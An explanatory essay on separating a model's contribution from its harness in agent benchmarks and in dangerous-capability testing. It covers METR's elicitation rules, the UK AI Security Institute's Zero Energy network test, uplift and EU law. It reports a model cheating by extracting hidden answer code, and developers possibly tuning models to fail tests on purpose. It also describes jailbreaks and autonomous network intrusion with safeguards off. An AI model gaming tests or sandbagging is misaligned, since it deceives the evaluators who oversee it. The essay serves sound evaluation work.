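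Real comparisons vary just as widely. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model both in a shared harness and in its developer's own. The range of the model effects was 5.2 times the range of the harness effects. But the models ran from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so large differences between them were to be expected. On a public SWE-bench leaderboard, *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of 22.8 points between Claude models in the same harness, and a gap of up to 19.4 points between harnesses with the same model.

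### Dividing the credit

Suppose a company replaces model A in the plain harness with model B in the rich one, and its score rises from 40% to 70%. How much of the 30-point gain should it credit to the new model? The answer depends on which change it makes first:

- If it changes the model first, the model adds 40 points and the harness then takes away 10.
- If it changes the harness first, the harness adds 20 points and the model then adds 10.

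The Shapley value, which split the score between a model and Python in the multiplication example, averages each part's contribution over the possible orders of adding the parts. Here it gives the model 25 points and the harness 5. The same method works with more parts, but the number of orders grows quickly, reaching 24 with four parts.

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists four rules and notes that only the Shapley value satisfies all of them. The parts' shares must add up to the total. Two parts that add the same amount to every combination of the others must get equal shares, and a part that never adds anything must get nothing. The shares for two tests combined must equal the sum of the shares for each.

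These are reasonable rules for business partners who have to divide a profit, and *Why did the distribution change?* presents them as conditions of fairness. They are not evidence about causes. In the example, the harness gets credit for 5 points, but changing it never produces a gain of 5 points. A company that already had model B and bought the rich harness hoping to gain 5 points would lose 10.

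The shares also depend on the starting point. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes the related point that the rules apply to whatever scoring function the analyst has set up, which can be done in several ways. Suppose the company compares its system with having no model or no harness. A model without a harness can't open a file, and a harness without a model does nothing, so each scores zero alone. The Shapley value then splits every score equally between them. Model B scores 80 points in the plain harness, so each gets 40, even if the harness is only 100 lines long.

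A component's Shapley value can hide how much its contribution depends on other components. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) divided a search agent's work into four roles and gave some of them to a further-trained version of the model. With Llama-3.2-3B, giving the trained version only the reasoning role raised accuracy by 0.1 points, yet that role's Shapley value was 10.3. The other 10.2 points were its share of gains that appeared only when the trained version also took on other roles, especially decision-making. With Qwen2.5-3B, reasoning added 18.8 points by itself and had a Shapley value of 20.6. An engineer who saw only the two Shapley values would not know that upgrading just the reasoning role would barely raise Llama's accuracy.

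### When changing the harness makes little difference

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common belief that a model works best in its own developer's harness. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted 80 programming tasks, twice in its developer's harness and twice in deepagents, which works with any company's models. The tasks were either private or newer than the models' training data. Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. Both results are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.8 runs from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better in Anthropic's harness, so the experiment found no clear difference but can't rule out a substantial one.

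The average for Opus 4.8 also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from existing software projects and 23.7 points better on 19 contest problems. If there had been equal numbers of each, it would have been about 7 points ahead. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

The scoring rule also mattered. With Opus 4.8, deepagents hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, while Anthropic's harness hit it in one. The grader tested whatever code existed when time ran out, and passed 11 of deepagents' 32 unfinished runs. If it had counted every unfinished run as a failure, Anthropic's harness would have led by about six points.

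Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated many runs unchanged to see how much the results varied by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically altered 13% of outcomes, and so did repeating a run unchanged. Changing the model altered 26%.

No harness was best overall. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind both of them with Qwen3.8-27B, but on the hardest tasks it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. OpenCode probably fell behind with Qwen because, unlike Claude Code, it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. OpenCode lost 33 tasks after replies were cut off in this way.

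The harnesses differed more in cost, though this also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar contrast in a smaller experiment, where harnesses differed by at most 8 points in success but by a factor of up to 40 in the amount of text processed per solved task.

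### When it makes a large difference

In *Harness-Bench*, ten models attempted 274 everyday work tasks in seven harnesses. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose.

Qwen struggled in Goose partly because Goose had no tool for reading text files. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen tried to call a missing tool 69 times, nearly always to read a file. Other models read files through Goose's command line. But these failed calls affected only 33 of 261 tasks, too few to account for the whole gap. In some other runs, Qwen worked out what to do and then kept reconsidering the details without producing anything. The same model did well in mini-SWE-agent in Liu and Han's tests, although that harness offers only a command line. The model can evidently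 work without a file-reading tool, so something else about Goose or the tasks must have contributed.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested seven general-purpose harnesses with three models on 350 coding tasks, running each combination three times. The gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash and about 10 points for each of the other two models. Hermes Agent scored highest with all three models. The lowest-scoring harness was also the cheapest with every model.

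An even larger gap came from how the harness collected the model's changes. In a basic set-up, GLM 5.1 had to write its changes as a *patch*, a text file that lists which lines to remove and add. It solved 19.3% of the tasks, and 69.1% of its patches could not be applied, often because of small errors in line numbers or formatting. When Zheng and colleagues let the model edit the files directly and had software produce the patch, it solved 71.2%, which suggests that the basic set-up had mostly measured whether the model could write a valid patch.

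How a harness manages memory can also matter. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens for its instructions, the conversation and file contents. Claude Code's opening instructions and tool descriptions alone would take up about 16,600 of those. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with a harness that kept the full conversation, and 72 with one that shortened old tool results and stepped in if the model got stuck. Lewis concludes that evaluators should treat the model and harness together as the system they are testing.

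### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in model strength. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less from one harness to another. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks whichever harness it used. A strong model can often work around a missing tool, and when it already solves nearly every task, a better harness can't raise its score much.

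On harder tasks, strong models may benefit more than weak ones from a harness with extra tools. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. OpenCode's advantage in repairing reported faults fell from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. But only the strongest models consistently did better in OpenCode when they had to write a whole program from scratch. Qwen3.7-Max, for example, scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 51.7% in OpenCode. Hu and colleagues point out that repairs usually follow a familiar routine and change only a few functions, and that models may have trained on many similar tasks. Larger jobs give a model more use for extra tools, provided it is good enough to use them.

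Large gaps also tend to appear when the weaker harness lacks something the task requires, which is hard to judge from its number of features. A command line lets a capable model read, edit and test code, so mini-SWE-agent can compete with much larger products. The basic set-up in *Claw-SWE-Bench* failed because it made the model write patches by hand, and Lewis's simpler harness failed because it could not handle a full memory.

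The same kind of feature can help in one experiment and hurt in another. Hu and colleagues found that shortening old material lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.9 points when it was writing whole programs, probably because the model lost details it needed later. Qwen3.7-Max also had room for far more text than Lewis's model, so it had less to gain from saving space. Lewis's improved harness both shortened old results and stepped in when the model was stuck, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the gain. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) warns that a harness may raise success by adding guidance, spending more or allowing more attempts at repair, so crediting one component requires a more specific comparison.

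Chance explains some of the smaller gaps. In one of Liu and Han's runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three harnesses. When they repeated it, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, and the difference was statistically significant on a standard test. With both runs combined, no difference was significant. They estimate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

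Comparing only the best and worst of many harnesses widens the gap that chance alone can produce. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus in which repeated runs of one unchanged system had a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points. If seven equally good harnesses varied by that much, the best and worst would differ by about 4 points on average. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance may explain much of their 5-point gaps. Chance can't plausibly explain a 39-point gap, or the 24-point gap in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, which is an average over three runs.

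### Skill with a familiar tool

Newer Claude models added invented fields to their edits in Pi, which suggests how an interaction between model and harness can arise. Ronacher found the problem in Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 but not in any older Claude model. The newer models were worse at using Pi's edit tool even though they were better programmers.

Ronacher's explanation is that Anthropic trains its newer models in Claude Code or something very like it. Claude Code's editing tool takes a file name, the old text, the new text and one optional setting. Pi's tool takes a list of edits, each containing only the old text and the new text. A model that has learned to expect an optional setting may make one up. The names the model invented varied widely, which is consistent with guessing. Because Claude Code ignores unknown fields, the model could have made this mistake in training and still been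 rewarded for completing the task.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check this account of the training. The problem depended heavily on what came earlier in the session, and a short request to edit a file did not reproduce it. The failures disappeared when Ronacher turned on a strict mode, which seems to prevent the model from writing fields the tool does not define.

Other evidence suggests that models learn habits that suit one harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, who found that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when run in another. The original models varied far less between harnesses.

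A developer's own harness is not always the best one for its models. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a DeepSeek model scored 4.4 points higher in its developer's harness than in a neutral one, while a GLM model scored 6.8 points lower. An unfamiliar tool doesn't always lower the final score either. Pi rejects a bad call and prompts the model to try again, so the mistake may only slow the model down. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved nearly the same number of the 45 hardest tasks as before.

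If Ronacher is right, part of Claude Code's apparent quality is a skill the model has learned. The model keeps this skill in any harness, but the skill is useful only where the tools are similar enough. A higher score in Claude Code would then be partly due to the model's training, even in an experiment that changed only the harness.

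## Why tests for dangerous capabilities count tools

Developers who compare coding agents mostly want to pick a good one, and a wrong choice costs them time and money. Other evaluators test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They usually give the model tools, for reasons that have little to do with who deserves the credit:

1. The harm a model can cause depends on what people can achieve with it, whichever part of the system does the work.
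2. Attackers can add tools to a model, often cheaply.
3. Underestimating a danger usually costs more than overestimating it.
4. Evaluators should therefore give the model at least the tools that a realistic attacker would have.

Few people would dispute that harm depends on the whole system, including the model and its tools. If a model writes a program that steals a hospital's patient records, the hospital is no better off than if the model had stolen them directly.

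Recent evidence also suggests that tools are cheap to add. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers can combine widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models. These frameworks are harnesses that security professionals built to test their own defences.

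Suppose that adding safeguards to a harmless model does 1 unit of harm and leaving them off a dangerous one does 20. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 1 − *p* with safeguards and 20*p* without them. Safeguards are the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. A threshold this low justifies acting on weak evidence, but it doesn't justify exaggerating that evidence, because if evaluators reported every model as dangerous, nobody could tell which ones needed safeguards.

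### METR's guidelines

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out an early version of this approach in its 2024 guidelines on elicitation. It gave three reasons for not testing a model exactly as supplied. Someone might modify the model later, especially if its developer publishes it or it is stolen. Users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools the evaluator never thought of. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail particular tests while leaving its abilities intact. METR therefore wanted a score that reflected what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all that work first.

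The model should at least have room to reason in writing, a command line, and some way to manage tasks too long for its input window. Before running the real test, the evaluator tries the model on practice tasks, reads the failures, and sorts them into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Meaning | Examples | What the evaluator does in the real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A simple fix would work on almost any task | Refusing; a bug that cuts off the instructions; giving up early | Fixes it and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success |
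| Real | There is no obvious fix | Lacking specialist knowledge; forgetting the goal; getting sums wrong when mental arithmetic is unavoidable | Leaves it as a failure |
| Trade-off | A simple fix would help here but might do harm elsewhere | Doing sums "mentally" when code was available; checking every step until the budget runs out | Fixes it, or leaves it as a failure after a reasonable attempt to fix it on the practice tasks |

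Arithmetic appears twice in the table because the significance of a mistake depends on whether the model can run code. Suppose a model partway through a long task multiplies two twelve-digit numbers without calling Python and gets the wrong answer. An instruction to use code would correct this, and an attacker could add one in a minute, so the mistake is weak evidence that the model is safe. METR classes it as a trade-off because a rule that suits one task may not suit others. For example, making GPT-4.1-mini use a calculator on school word problems lowered its score. If the model has no way to run code, the same mistake is a real failure. The non-calculator paper in GCSE mathematics deliberately imposes a similar restriction, but few attackers would face one.

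Several failures from earlier cases would count as spurious under METR's scheme. GLM 5.1's invalid patches are one example, because having software write the patch would work for any coding task. Like Harding and Sharadin, METR doesn't count a refusal against a model's ability.

Counting a refusal as a success goes further than this. METR allows it, but also allows fixing the refusal and running the task again. Rerunning the task gives better evidence, because a model that refuses at the start hasn't shown that it could have finished.

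The guidelines make it easier to correct a failure than a success. If a high score looks suspicious, METR recommends changing and rerunning the task only when there is a clear bug or when people also find the task easier than expected. Evaluators need specific evidence, not just a surprisingly good result, to exclude a task because the model had memorised the solution. The standard is stricter for successes because wrongly discarding one could hide a danger. The stricter standard also stops a developer from explaining away unwelcome results.

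METR suggested checking the whole elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Good elicitation should bring out the hidden ability without the password. Evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and another team should ideally try to prove them wrong.

METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. Better harnesses can also fix failures once classed as real, so a test may count a failure as real rather than spurious only because nobody has found the fix yet. For example, METR listed as a real failure the difficulty of compressing everything a model needs on a long task into its input window. By 2026, OpenAI had a general-purpose setting for this, called compaction, which GPT-5.6 Sol used on ARC-AGI-3.

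### When the model cheats

METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol followed much of this approach. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual refusals), access to the model's private reasoning, and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. METR ran its software tasks in its own harness, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

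METR reports a *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
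| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI.

Evaluators have to decide which ability a test is for before they can say which successes count, so they can't count everything a system achieves with its tools. A model that finds the answer to a programming task in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can write the program. But if the danger being tested is that a model might get round restrictions, finding the file is evidence of that danger.

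OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Zero Energy network

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a clearer result on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. In earlier test networks, the institute had planted a weak route for models to find. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no such route, because the aim was to see whether a model could find its own way through a network that experts had designed to be secure.

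Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started on a virtual computer running a version of Linux made for security testing. The model could reach the network but had no login details for it. The institute told it to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research division, and gave it no advice on how. The models had no internet access or human help.

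The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated security software, but no people or AI systems were watching for an attack and responding to it.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
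| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. According to some headlines, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in within five hours. That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It was the fastest of the twelve, and a typical run took about three times as long. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, but a system with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of achieving them.

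Some conditions made the task easier than the institute intended. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services, so the models had fewer possible ways in but also less to search.

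The institute thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes the institute's advice to read the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for this network and these defences, but the result isn't a floor for attacks on real companies, where a security team might notice an intruder and shut it out. The next version of the test will have separate starting points outside and inside the network, which should show how much the setup error helped.

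These results can't be compared with an unaided score, because a model without tools can't connect to anything, so the more useful comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol. If all three models had the same harness, the tools can't be the reason two of them always succeeded and the third never did. The institute cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The Astra models also built or repaired some of their own tools and ran experiments to test their ideas, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. Those tools are easier to credit to the model than ones that came with the virtual computer.

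The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that its results do not show how the models perform with their safeguards on, as in public use. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An ordinary user would therefore find it much harder to get such help. But someone may find a way past the safeguards, and OpenAI gives approved security professionals a version that refuses less. Testing ability and safeguards separately shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent.

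### What uplift subtracts

Counting tools can make a model look more dangerous than it is. If 30% of volunteers complete a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one using a chatbot and the web, but 28% succeed with only the web, the chatbot has made little difference. Risk assessors therefore measure what people can do with the model and its tools, then subtract what they could have done with the other tools they already have. The result is called *uplift*, and here it is 2 percentage points. It corresponds to the second difference in the multiplication example, which is what the model adds to the tools.

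OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework builds this subtraction into its thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The framework measures that help against unlimited access to a "baseline of tools available in 2021". Unlimited access makes the comparison stricter because people without the model still have good search engines, databases and software.

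Comparing each model with the tools available at a fixed date makes it harder to miss a danger that grows gradually. Suppose 10% of volunteers succeed with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models raises the rate by 6 points. Each model looks only slightly more dangerous than the one before it, but the fifth has an uplift of 30 points over the 2021 tools. However, that figure includes 24 points of help that people could already get from the fourth model, so withholding the fifth would remove only 6.

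Anthropic's draft scale for *jailbreaks*, prompts or methods that get past a model's safeguards, uses a baseline that moves as public tools improve. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that a jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. This baseline suits decisions about whether to fix a particular jailbreak, since fixing it gains little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The 2021 baseline is better for tracking how much AI as a whole has added to the danger.

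The framework also counts tools directly. At its highest level, "Critical", one biological criterion is that someone could connect the model to tools and equipment and have it complete the whole process without human help. One cybersecurity criterion refers to a "tool-augmented model". Another is that the model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. The AI Security Institute considers the Zero Energy results evidence of this.

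OpenAI was still using the framework in late 2026. METR cited the 2025 version (version 2) in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Thesis9, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models as Critical for cybersecurity in its system card of 17 November.

In the Zero Energy test, the institute did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker. The published comparisons are only between models. A skilled person with the same virtual computer might also have got in, perhaps more slowly or at greater expense. In the attacks the NCSC described, the AI agents' tools gave typical attackers nothing they couldn't already get, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This kind of uplift would increase the number of attacks someone could afford to try, but a test of only whether an attack is possible would not detect it.

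### Tools in European law

The European Union's AI Act also treats tools as evidence about a model. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly those capable enough to cause serious, large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models.

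Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it does so. The list includes the model's size, training data and number of users, tests of its capabilities, its level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, uses the same words.

The Act doesn't explain what counts as access. A developer may offer a model without a code interpreter, but a user can connect one in a few minutes. If only the developer's own tools counted, the same model might look less risky because the developer left customers to connect the interpreter themselves.

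The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, addresses tools more directly. It is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" when they evaluate a model. They must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as people who might misuse it realistically could. Their tests must also match how they expect people to use the model, including equivalent harnesses and tools. A developer that expected customers to build agents with the model would not meet this standard if it tested only the bare network.

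The duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its availability if necessary.

### Blaming the model for the harness

If a regulator restricts a model because of a score that the harness mostly produced, the restriction may achieve very little. Riegler and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a program of about 550 lines in which they planted nine security flaws. They built a harness around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), small enough to run on a laptop. The harness searched the code for known patterns, supplied test inputs that the researchers had prepared by hand, and detected crashes automatically.

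The full system found all nine flaws. When the researchers removed the pattern search and the prepared inputs, the model pointed to the right lines for two flaws, and none of its own test inputs triggered any of the nine. In the full system, only one flaw was credited to the model, and the harness had found that one too. Someone who reported that the model could find all nine flaws would credit it with work that conventional software had done.

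The perfect score means little by itself, because the researchers had revised the harness repeatedly while testing it on the same nine flaws. In one early version, part of the system read the answers from comments in the code and reported a false 100%. The experiment also used only one tiny model and one small program, so it shows that a combined score can be badly misleading, but not how often this happens with leading models. Riegler and colleagues accept that their results do not show harnesses matter more than models.

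Riegler and colleagues see a similar mistake in a US government decision. In June 2026, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and to comply, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws were fairly simple, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers tested the safeguards. Riegler and colleagues argue that the original finding concerned a model, a prompt and a task together, while the restriction applied only to the model.

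A combined score is still the right one for deciding whether there is a danger, but deciding what to restrict also requires testing the parts in different combinations. Suppose people succeed at a harmful task 10% of the time with ordinary tools and 65% of the time with a specialised harness and a new model. Restricting the new model would lower the success rate by only 5 percentage points if people reach 60% with an older public model in the same harness, but by 50 points if they reach only 15% with it.

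Measuring uplift properly therefore answers much of the objection. In the experiment with nine flaws, the harness would probably have found all of them without the model, so the model's uplift would have been zero. Riegler and colleagues infer this from which part of the system found each flaw, but testing the harness alone would have given stronger evidence.

A practical reply is that a developer or government can control access to a model on a company's servers, but nobody can recall a harness once its code is public. Riegler and colleagues accept that restricting models can gain time and is a reasonable precaution, because a developer can't know what others will elicit, but they doubt that it gains much time. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier 32-step network test by the AI Security Institute, in 3 of 10 attempts. By the end of the same month, the institute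 had reported that a second company's model had completed it in 2 of 10.

One might also argue that building a good harness takes expertise that most attackers lack, so keeping the strongest models from those attackers prevents harm. The researchers' own harness took months of work, and the small model found almost nothing without it. The researchers reply that the rules mainly target governments and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can use a harness once somebody publishes it. The NCSC's warning about ready-made frameworks supports the second point. But those attacks used known weaknesses, so they are weaker evidence that a public harness would let an ordinary criminal break into a well-defended network.

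Riegler and colleagues want whoever controls a system to be responsible for assessing it, including the person who builds the harness. European law doesn't clearly cover that person. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Building a harness uses no training computation, so it falls below that threshold. The proposed duty would apply to the companies and evaluators whose scores regulators rely on, though the researchers acknowledge that it wouldn't stop criminals.

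### When assessors still need an unaided test

Sceptics of machine reasoning gave models the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without tools to find out what the networks could do by themselves. Risk assessors sometimes need to know this too, but for a different reason.

Testing a model without tools can help developers choose a safeguard. If a model gives dangerous biological advice only when it can search a specialist database, controlling access to the database may be enough. If it gives the same advice with no tools, the knowledge is in the network, and restricting the database won't help. Testing without tools matters most before a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. After that, the developer can't withdraw the knowledge, monitor how people use the model or decide which tools they add.

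Tests without tools can also distinguish between models whose tool-assisted scores have reached the maximum. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time, so the success rate can't show which is more capable, though the newer model was faster and cheaper. Testing the reasoning behind such work without tools might reveal a difference that would matter on a harder network.

A high score without tools is a clear warning, because an attacker would not need to add anything. But a model may score low only because it lacks a tool that an attacker could connect in minutes, so a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe.
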